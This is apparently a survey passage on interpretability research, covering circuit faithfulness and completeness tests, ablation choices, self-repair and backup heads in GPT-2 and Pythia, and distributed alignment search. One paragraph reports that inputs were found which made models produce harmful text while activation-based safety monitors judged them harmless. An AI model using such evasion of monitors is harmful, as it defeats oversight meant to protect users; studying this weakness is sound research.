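Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest set of edges with the best faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and only one edge from each OR gate. Adding the other OR edges would not bring the circuit's output any closer to the network's. A faithful circuit can therefore omit a component that is active in the normal run and just as capable of producing the output as the one it keeps. A network with ten two-edge OR gates would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such circuits, all equal in faithfulness and size.

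To measure completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the network and check that the network can no longer do the task. Wang and colleagues remove a subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full network, then compare how the two perform. Chen and colleagues' test is roughly the case where K is the whole circuit, and faithfulness is the case where K is empty. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

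They solve this by running each search in both directions. In ACDC, for instance, they add an edge's noising and denoising effects and keep the edge if the sum exceeds the threshold. To sort the edges by gate, they run the two searches separately. They classify an edge as AND if only the noising search finds it, as OR if only the denoising search does, and as ADDER if both do.

The tests used GPT-2 small, with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning on three tasks, including IOI. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. At 1,000 edges on IOI, pairs of noising-only circuits differed by about 90 more edges than pairs of combined circuits with EdgePruning, and by about 22 more with ACDC. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones,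 except with EAP, where they were more faithful.

The OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, fed into one S-inhibition head. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable parts and AND gates connect parts that must work together.

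The counts of each type from ACDC are uncertain, however. The classification requires noising and denoising circuits of comparable size, and Chen and colleagues assume that equal numbers of edges are best. Their analysis also implies that a greedy noising search keeps one edge of each OR gate. Denoising finds that edge too, so the rule would classify it as ADDER, and a two-edge OR gate would appear to be one OR edge and one ADDER edge.

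Both tests miss some components. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three units are on, and all three are on in the normal run and off in the altered run. Switching one unit off in the normal run or on in the altered run doesn't change the output. A greedy search in both directions would drop the first unit it tested and keep the other two. This pair would be faithful, and removing it would make the task fail, so it would pass both tests that Chen and colleagues use. Only an intermediate choice of K reveals the omission. Removing one unit of the pair leaves the network with two units, so it still works, but leaves the circuit with one, so it fails.

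### How the ablation method affects faithfulness

Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They listed six choices that researchers make, such as whether to ablate whole components or single edges, which replacement values to use, and whether to ablate at every token. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

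They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, and using resampled values instead of means lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated specific edges at specific tokens. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the full network did.

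The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt scores 1,000%. On IOI, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

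Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm they knew. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the token's position, which is the same on every prompt. The edge seems unnecessary under resampling, which preserves this information, but zero ablation removes the information and makes the output wrong. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with resampled values, so their methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

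They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation suits a researcher who wants to know what determines which name GPT-2 outputs, whereas zero ablation also covers why the model outputs a name at all. This explains some of the disagreement between scores, but a score above 100% remains hard to interpret under any definition of the task.

### Stability across prompts

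The circuit that a search finds also depends on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average estimated from limited data. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from each dataset and repeated the search on each sample, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits with 50 edges in common would score 50/150, or 0.33.

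The circuits varied greatly with the sample, the wording of the prompts and the settings of the search. Approximation caused only part of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge on IOI in GPT-2 small, the effects still varied widely from prompt to prompt. Gradient estimates added more error, and the final selection could turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes. They note that earlier statistical tests by Shi and colleagues assess whether a given circuit is faithful, but not whether new data would produce the same one.

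Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduce one source of this variation by correcting how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in steps and weights the gradient at each step equally, even at steps where the activation doesn't change. Suppose an activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first quarter of the move and then stays there, and the output is its square. The true effect is 1, but EAP-IG gives 1.75 because it keeps counting the steep gradient after the activation has stopped changing. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in the activation at that step and gives 1. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's.

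The circuit found for a task can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, where GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They therefore doubt that one circuit can explain a task that people can phrase in countless ways. They found no strong evidence that training models to use fewer connections solves the problem.

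They are less worried about extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts. These tend to occur when the full network barely distinguishes between the two answers, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero, as in the 1,000% example.

A search may find different circuits in two samples because each run kept a different edge of the same OR gate, or because the model uses different mechanisms for the two sets of prompts, so instability is not in itself evidence of redundancy. A researcher could distinguish these cases with Mueller's test for overdetermination, ablating the edges unique to the first circuit, then those unique to the second, then both groups together, all on the same prompts.

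### Averages over subsets

Testing only pairs of attention heads is feasible in a small model such as GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. But the model's 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs, and its heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes.

One way to summarise so many combinations is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a network, it starts with every component ablated and restores them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders. With two components, each comes first half the time and second half the time:

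| Component | Change if restored first | Change if restored second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input to an OR gate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either input to an AND gate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either of two units that each add 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A backup that acts only if the main component is off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| An idle unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value assigns credit to both inputs to an OR gate, which noising alone would miss, and none to an idle unit. However, it cannot distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate or a sum. It also assigns a backup component half the credit for an output, even though the backup contributes nothing to that output in the normal run.

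For a pair, the change from restoring a component first is its denoising effect, and the change from restoring it second is its noising effect. Reporting the two effects separately would distinguish the OR gate from the AND gate and the sum, but not from the backup. Telling the OR gate from the backup requires checking whether the component is active without intervention. With more than two components, the Shapley value also includes the effect of restoring a component after some, but not all, of the others. It gives each unit in the two-out-of-three example a value of 1/3, although noising or denoising any single unit has no effect.

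Gradient methods that follow a path can give similar results with much less computation. Suppose the output is min(1, A₁ + A₂) and both units rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each unit is 1 until both reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so EAP-IG and CEAP each give both units a score of 0.5. Plain EAP, with its gradient taken in the normal run, gives both a score of 0.

Researchers can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. For 144 heads, 1,000 orders would take about 144,000 runs per prompt. Sampling works well for estimating an average but can miss a rare combination with a large effect. When Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, they missed the mismatches that their greedy search found.

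## Experiments that remove a component and measure how the others respond

Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, which did little harm to its performance on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They then measured the remaining heads again. Several later heads, which they called backup name movers, now did more to copy the right name into the output. The two negative name movers lowered the right name's score by less than before.

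A network can recover from the removal of a component because some of the remaining components contribute more to the answer and others stop suppressing it. Researchers disagree about how much of the recovery comes from each effect.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They ablated one layer at a time on prompts that ask for a fact, and compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with its total effect. Some layers had a large direct effect but a small total effect, because later layers typically compensated for about 70% of the drop in the logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

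After researchers ablated an attention layer in Chinchilla, other attention layers compensated by contributing more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random units and might be expected to encourage backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They found that self-repair was noisy and doubted that it had a single explanation, but they identified two partial explanations.

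The first is the rescaling step just before the final matrix. Suppose this step divides a vector by its length, and only the vector's first number counts towards the answer. If the vector is (6, 8), its length is 10 and the answer's score is 0.6. Removing a component that added (3, 4) leaves (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score is still 0.6 even though no other component has changed its output. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.3.

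The second is what they call anti-erasure, in which some neurons in late MLP layers counteract the output of an earlier head. When that head is ablated, these neurons counteract less, and the answer recovers part of its score. McDougall and colleagues had described a similar process in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. This head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so a weaker prediction leads to weaker suppression.

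### Conditional co-ablation

These studies removed a component and looked for whatever changed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a systematic search. The researcher supplies a set of components S, such as the three name movers, and the method tests each remaining component *u* twice:

score(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect with S removed − size of *u*'s effect with S present

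An effect here is the change in logits across the whole vocabulary when *u* is ablated. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighting each token by its probability in the normal run. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that matters equally with and without S also scores zero, however important it is.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component, which is a reason to remove S. In their example, a main path *q*, a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n* all equal 1 in the normal run, and the output is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

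| | Output | Output with *b* ablated | Output with *n* ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main path present (*q* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main path removed (*q* = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact network, *b* and *n* have the same activation, and ablating either has no effect. Both also have zero gradient, in *b*'s case because it is multiplied by 1 − *q*. Any score calculated from these three measurements is therefore the same for both. Ablating *b* changes the output only after *q* is removed.

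When *q* and *b* are 0 or 1, however, *q* + (1 − *q*)*b* equals *q* OR *b*. The formula is symmetric in *q* and *b*, so only the researcher's choice of S makes one the main path and the other the backup. Conditional co-ablation therefore finds a redundant component without showing whether the case is preemption or overdetermination.

### Adding up the interactions

The second proof in Gong and colleagues concerns what a component's extra effect consists of. For two units *u* and *s*, the interaction is the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone:

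I(*u*, *s*) = effect(*u* and *s*) − effect(*u*) − effect(*s*)

The effect of removing *u* when *s* is already gone is then effect(*u*) + I(*u*, *s*). With both units at 1 in the normal run, three simple rules give:

| Output rule | Remove *u* | Remove *s* | Remove both | Interaction | Remove *u* after *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* OR *s* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *u* AND *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
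| *u* + *s* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

*u*'s effect grows in the OR gate, stays the same in the sum and shrinks in the AND gate, so ranking by growth puts the OR gate first.

If S has two members, *s* and *t*, the extra effect of *u* is I(*u*, *s*) + I(*u*, *t*) + I(*u*, *s*, *t*). The last term is the part of the extra effect that the pair terms don't account for. In an OR gate with three inputs, removing any two changes nothing, so both pair terms are zero and the three-way term is 1, which means a search that tested only pairs would miss this gate.

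Conditional co-ablation measures the sum of the interactions without calculating each one. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the set of name movers, it needs 283 runs beyond the clean one, while testing all the pairs needs 567. But a component's positive and negative interactions may cancel, in which case it would show no growth.

### Recovering the backups on the IOI task

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with 96 IOI prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups already helped in the intact network, so they were not dormant in the strict sense of the proof. Ablating the name movers and backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

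The main test was whether the method ranks the eight backups above the other 133 heads. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a head randomly chosen from the other 133. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
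| Effect of ablation with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Growth in direct effect on the two names | 0.971 |

The comparison with 0.665 favors methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and measuring direct effects. The method in the last row uses nearly the same measurement and has the highest score. The row above it shows that one can also find the backups without removing anything, by looking for heads that tend to be active together with the name movers. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time.

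A ranking with a high AUC can also have errors near the top. The eight highest-ranked heads included four of the eight backup heads, and the top 20 included six.

Other results give better evidence that the method detects something specific. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size elsewhere doesn't reveal the same backups. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. When the divisors were held at their normal values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

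Next, they removed the name movers but fixed the outputs of selected heads at their values from the intact network, so that these heads could not respond. This reduced the margin by 0.90 for the method's top eight heads, by 0.57 for the documented backups, and by an average of 0.27 for random sets, though the results for random sets varied widely. The heads selected by the method therefore contribute to the recovery, including some that nobody had labelled as backups.

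The last IOI test measured completeness. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full network and from a circuit, then compared how much the margin fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 after they added the top eight heads, and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal, regardless of growth, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, so a circuit can match the network's overall response without containing the right backups.

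The evidence from other settings is weaker. For four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the researchers compared the growth score with the damage done by preventing each head from responding. The correlation between the two rankings was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. The researchers also studied induction heads in eight other models. Circuits completed by the method beat randomly completed ones in all eight, but beat those completed by simply adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

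### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that other components already respond to a component's signal in the normal run, and that ablating the component only changes the input to which they respond. They therefore reject the idea that the other components start compensating after an ablation.

Most of their experiments ask a model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to a series of values instead of simply deleting it. If a neuron has the value *a* on a statement and *a*′ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value *v* is:

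dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*), where *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, which removes its information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 4, mean ablation is a dose of 0 for this pair. For a pair with values of 6 and 5, the same mean is a dose of −3, because the dose is scaled by the difference between the two values, which is smaller here. Mean ablation can thus remove the signal on one prompt and push the neuron far past the opposite value on another. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

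### The dose law

For each component that could receive the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the right verdict at each dose. They did this by giving the component the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recording how far the margin fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the results roughly followed a line:

E = own + γ × dose

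Here E is the component's contribution, "own" is its contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ (gamma) is the slope. Counterweights are components with a negative slope, and relays are components with a positive slope.

For example, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has an "own" value of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73 on true statements. The fitted line gives a contribution of −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 with the signal removed and 0.40 with the signal reversed. An ablation that removed the signal would seem to make this neuron compensate by 0.73, but on Ahmad and colleagues' account the neuron simply has less to oppose.

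The tests covered 81 components, chosen because their weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity. For 68 of them, the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion could be quite different among components chosen another way. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

If a component switched on only after some loss of signal, its response would stay level and then rise. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted 65 to 91% of the variation at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model, and slightly curved lines did better. The response is therefore smooth, but the tests do not show that it is exactly straight. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the law may not hold for the larger doses that ordinary ablation often produces.

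The strength of the response also appears to be partly predictable from the weights. In each model, components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, this alignment predicted a component's effect in the normal run about equally well, and it does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

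Ahmad and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The core consisted of two of the name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads of the published circuit were in later layers, where the change could affect them.

| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
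| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Seven heads, all counterweights, followed the law. Heads 10.6 and 10.1 hardly responded. Head 11.10's response was curved, apparently because it receives much of the core's signal through 10.7. When the researchers dosed 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

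Some of these classifications depend on whether the fit includes the normal run. Without it, two of the heads no longer pass, and a head in layer 8 that the intervention cannot affect passes.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe backup components that become important after another component is removed. Ahmad and colleagues reply that these components are counterweights, and that the removal releases an existing opposition rather than recruiting a backup.

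A negative slope is not enough to support this conclusion. For example, a head that contributes 0.5 − 0.3 × dose contributes 0.2 in the normal run and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Its slope would classify it as a counterweight, even though it helps the right answer throughout. The documented backups appear to be closer to this case, because their combined direct contribution was already positive before the removal. It rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and heads that merely stopped opposing the right answer could not produce that rise. The counterweight description fits head 10.7 much better, because that head lowers the right answer's score in the normal run.

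The dose law holds even for the backup in the proof. If *q* is the dose, with 1 as normal and 0 as removed, ablating *b* lowers the output by 1 − *q*, which is a straight line with an "own" value of 1 and a slope of −1. So *b* contributes nothing in the normal run and contributes more as *q* falls. This can be described either as a fixed response to *q* or as the loss of *q* recruiting *b*, and the output at every dose is the same under both descriptions.

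Researchers could still distinguish the accounts by finding out whether any component stays inactive until the loss of signal passes some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found few signs of this among the components they tested, but acknowledge that their results don't rule it out elsewhere. The other side's evidence doesn't require a threshold either. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name movers made the backups respond more, which is consistent with a graded response.

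Conditional co-ablation requires the user to supply the right set S, and it measures growth without explaining what in the network causes it. It also ignores the direction of an effect and uses only its size, so a component that became more harmful after the removal could score highly. The dose law describes each component's response but doesn't show whether the responses together account for the whole recovery. On IOI, it also leaves out backups in the same layer as the name movers, and two of the later backups showed no measurable response.

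### Measuring both kinds of recovery

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of recovery at once. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name on the IOI task and divided up the result:

harm to the output = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − rescaling

They identified suppressing heads separately, as heads whose weights lower the score of the token they attend to. The backup response is the total change in the direct contributions of all the other heads and MLP layers.

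When the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. The backup response contributed 0.51 logits and the release of suppression contributed 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the normal run, so they had little more suppression to release. When the researchers ablated 20 or more heads, the backup response contributed at least twice as much as the release of suppression.

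The balance varied a good deal between models. The table shows results for six Pythia models of different sizes, tested on 2,000 new prompts with roughly equal damage. All figures are in logits. Negative harm means the right answer's lead grew.

| Parameters | Removed contribution | Released suppression | Backup response | Rescaling | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
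| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the smallest model, most of the recovery came from weaker suppression, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but in the next two models it came almost entirely from the other components. Weaker suppression alone therefore cannot explain self-repair across these models.

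The figures do not completely settle the dispute, because the researchers counted every component they had not classed as a suppressor towards the backup response. A neuron that normally opposes the answer, and opposes it less after the ablation, would count as backup if it failed their test for suppressing heads. Separating backup from weakened opposition would require dividing the backup response into components that helped in the normal run and components that hindered.

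Another experiment suggests that backup heads and suppressing heads respond to different things. The researchers left the retrieval heads in place but removed their output from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, while the backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less. A backup head's response therefore seems to depend on wider changes in the network. This fits poorly with an account in which each component responds directly to the core, though indirect routes, like the one through 10.7, might explain it.

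The two kinds of recovery can also substitute for each other. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a single backup head supplied most of the positive response. Holding it at its normal output increased the harm by only 0.10, but holding the suppressing heads as well increased it by 1.04. Suppression had barely changed in the ordinary ablation, so it most likely weakened once the backup head could not respond. An experiment that blocked only the backup head would have greatly underestimated its contribution.

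In the three largest models, most of the damage reached the output, even though these models still had backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net change in the other attention heads was only 0.07, but preventing 34 selected heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may partly cancel in the net figure, but they did not test this.

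Self-repair also occurs when nothing is deleted. In the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers stored the weights of ten retrieval heads at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right answer's lead fell by only 0.54.

### Whether redundancy undermines explanation by components

Some critics argue from these results that functions are multiply realisable even within a single network. The term comes from the philosophy of mind and means that different physical arrangements can perform the same function, as both a brain and a computer can add. The critics say that if a model still names Mary after losing its name movers, the behaviour does not belong to those heads, and it is a mistake to explain it by listing components. Work on safety monitors seems to support them. Bailey and colleagues (2024) found inputs that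 made language models produce harmful text while every monitor tested classified their internal activations as harmless.

One reply is that the main component still contributed to the output even if a backup could have replaced it, just as Suzy still played a part in breaking the bottle even though Billy was ready. The name movers supply much of the right name's score in the intact network, and other heads replace them only in a different run, where the name movers have been removed. This answers the critics about how a particular output came about, but predicting what the model would do without those heads also requires knowing what the backups would do. The monitors have a related weakness because they rely on a typical pattern of activations for harmful text, and other patterns can lead to the same text.

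A second reply is that the alternatives can be found and listed. Particular heads compensate when the name movers are removed, but not when other sets of similar importance are removed. A circuit that includes those heads predicts the network's response better than one that leaves them out. Redundancy is also limited, since the output of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model lost more than two thirds of the removed contribution.

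*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is broken and ungrammatical, and in Wernicke's it is fluent but makes little sense. The search first ranks heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then removes them together until a classifier recognises the intended type of speech, and finally restores any whose removal was unnecessary. It succeeded in 38 of 42 settings across seven models. This offers some further support for the view that not every function is spread evenly through the network, since such specific deficits should otherwise be hard to produce.

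But the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped heavily. The search also selected heads whose removal produced a given deficit, so it shows that removing them is enough to cause that deficit. Removing other sets might have caused it equally well, and the selected heads may not be where the intact model handles grammar or meaning.

The critics' case is stronger when no particular head seems to matter. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models answer correctly when part of the input is missing or wrong. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in a layer of a small transformer trained on number sequences, and accuracy stayed close to normal when averaged over the layers. The model is recovering from a damaged input rather than a damaged network, so this is not self-repair in the usual sense. But the result shows that a list of important heads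 can be the wrong kind of explanation.

The researchers could still locate the process by restoring clean activations at one position at a time. The corrupted positions mattered most in the first layer, intact positions mattered most by layers 3 and 4, and nearly all the effect was at the final position by the last layers. The researchers ablated heads in only one layer at a time, so heads in other layers may have performed the same function.

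A third reply uses the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm can have a single variable for the name to be copied, and a group of heads can carry that variable together. The algorithm then stays the same when one head's contribution replaces another's. This works only if the group includes the backup heads and researchers test the group with some of its members removed.

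## Experiments that align a network with a proposed algorithm

Researchers test whether part of a network carries a variable of an algorithm by making matching changes to the part and the variable, then comparing the outputs of the network and the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, they run the network and the algorithm on one input, but set the part and the variable to the values they have on another input.

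### Swapping values in both models

The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the method with its adding network and the algorithm (*a* + *b*) + *c*, where S is the subtotal *a* + *b*. To test whether the neuron L3 carries S, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 3, 5), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record S, which is 9.
3. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 9. It returns 9 + 5, so the prediction is 14.
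4. Run the network on the source and record the value of L3.
5. Run the network on the base with L3 overwritten by that value, and compare the output with 14.

The network also returns 14. The researcher did not need to know how L3 encodes the subtotal. If L3 held −2 times the subtotal and the output rule compensated, copying L3's value from the source would work equally well.

Some pairs of inputs are poor tests. The source (2, 2, 7) has the same subtotal as the base, 4, so the algorithm predicts no change. With this pair, L2 would pass as the carrier of S, although the source (4, 5, 6) rules it out.

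Researchers can also replace two variables at once, taking each value from a different source input. If S comes from (4, 5, 6) and *c* comes from (0, 0, 2), the algorithm predicts 9 + 2 = 11. The network also outputs 11 when L3 takes its value from the first source and L1 from the second. The number of possible tests grows quickly. The task of comparing two pairs of shapes, with three kinds of shape, has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample.

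### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests on which the network and the algorithm agree. Let N(*b*, P ← P(*s*)) be the network's output on base *b* when part P takes its value from source *s*, and let A(*b*, V ← V(*s*)) be the algorithm's output when variable V does the same. Then:

IIA = (number of pairs (*b*, *s*) with N(*b*, P ← P(*s*)) = A(*b*, V ← V(*s*))) / (number of pairs tested)

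If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*. With other sources, a network that always gives the right answer can still have a low IIA, because it may compute its answers differently from the algorithm.

If the inputs to the adding network are digits from 0 to 9, L3 has an IIA of 100% as the carrier of S. L2 has an IIA of 6.7%, because the base and the source happen to have the same subtotal in 6.7% of pairs. On tasks with only two possible answers, a part that does nothing can score far higher.

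### Distributed alignment search

The earlier example of a network that computes *x*₁ AND *x*₂ shows why the choice of coordinates matters. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output is 1 if 1.28 times the first neuron plus 0.60 times the second equals 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
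| Source (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Base with neuron 1 patched | 1.28 | 0.94 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate patched | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |

The algorithm takes *x*₁ = 1 from the source and keeps *x*₂ = 1 from the base, so it predicts 1. Patching neuron 1 gives 0. Patching the rotated coordinate, which holds *x*₁ exactly, gives 1. The network outputs 1 only when the sum equals 2, but neuron 1 would also fail under a looser rule that accepted any sum of 2 or more. This patch would then pass, but patching neuron 1 from the source (1, 0) would give a sum of 1.77, which is too low.

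This example has 16 pairs of base and source. Patching the rotated coordinate matches the algorithm on all 16, and patching neuron 1 matches it on 13, an IIA of 81%. But a patch that changed nothing would match it on 12, or 75%, so neuron 1 does only slightly better than a part with no effect.

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions *k*. DAS then looks for *k* directions in the activation vector at that place, each at right angles to the others, that carry the algorithm's variable. If the columns of the matrix Q are those directions, each of length 1, the patched vector is:

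*h* patched = *h* base + QQᵀ(*h* source − *h* base)

This replaces the base's coordinates along the *k* directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It is equivalent to rotating both vectors, swapping *k* coordinates and rotating back.

The network then continues from the patched vector. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network assigns to the algorithm's answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to reduce the total loss, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The mathematics also allows non-linear maps, but these experiments used only rotations.

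### The first results

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, the same task as with the pairs of shapes. All the networks solved the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA in any layer for three algorithms that also solve the task. Chance IIA is 50%.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Best group of neurons found by search |
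|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 55% | 54% |

A search over groups of neurons would have suggested that the network doesn't compute the two equalities separately, but DAS found both in the first layer. These results are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the alignment, so they may somewhat overstate how well the alignment works.

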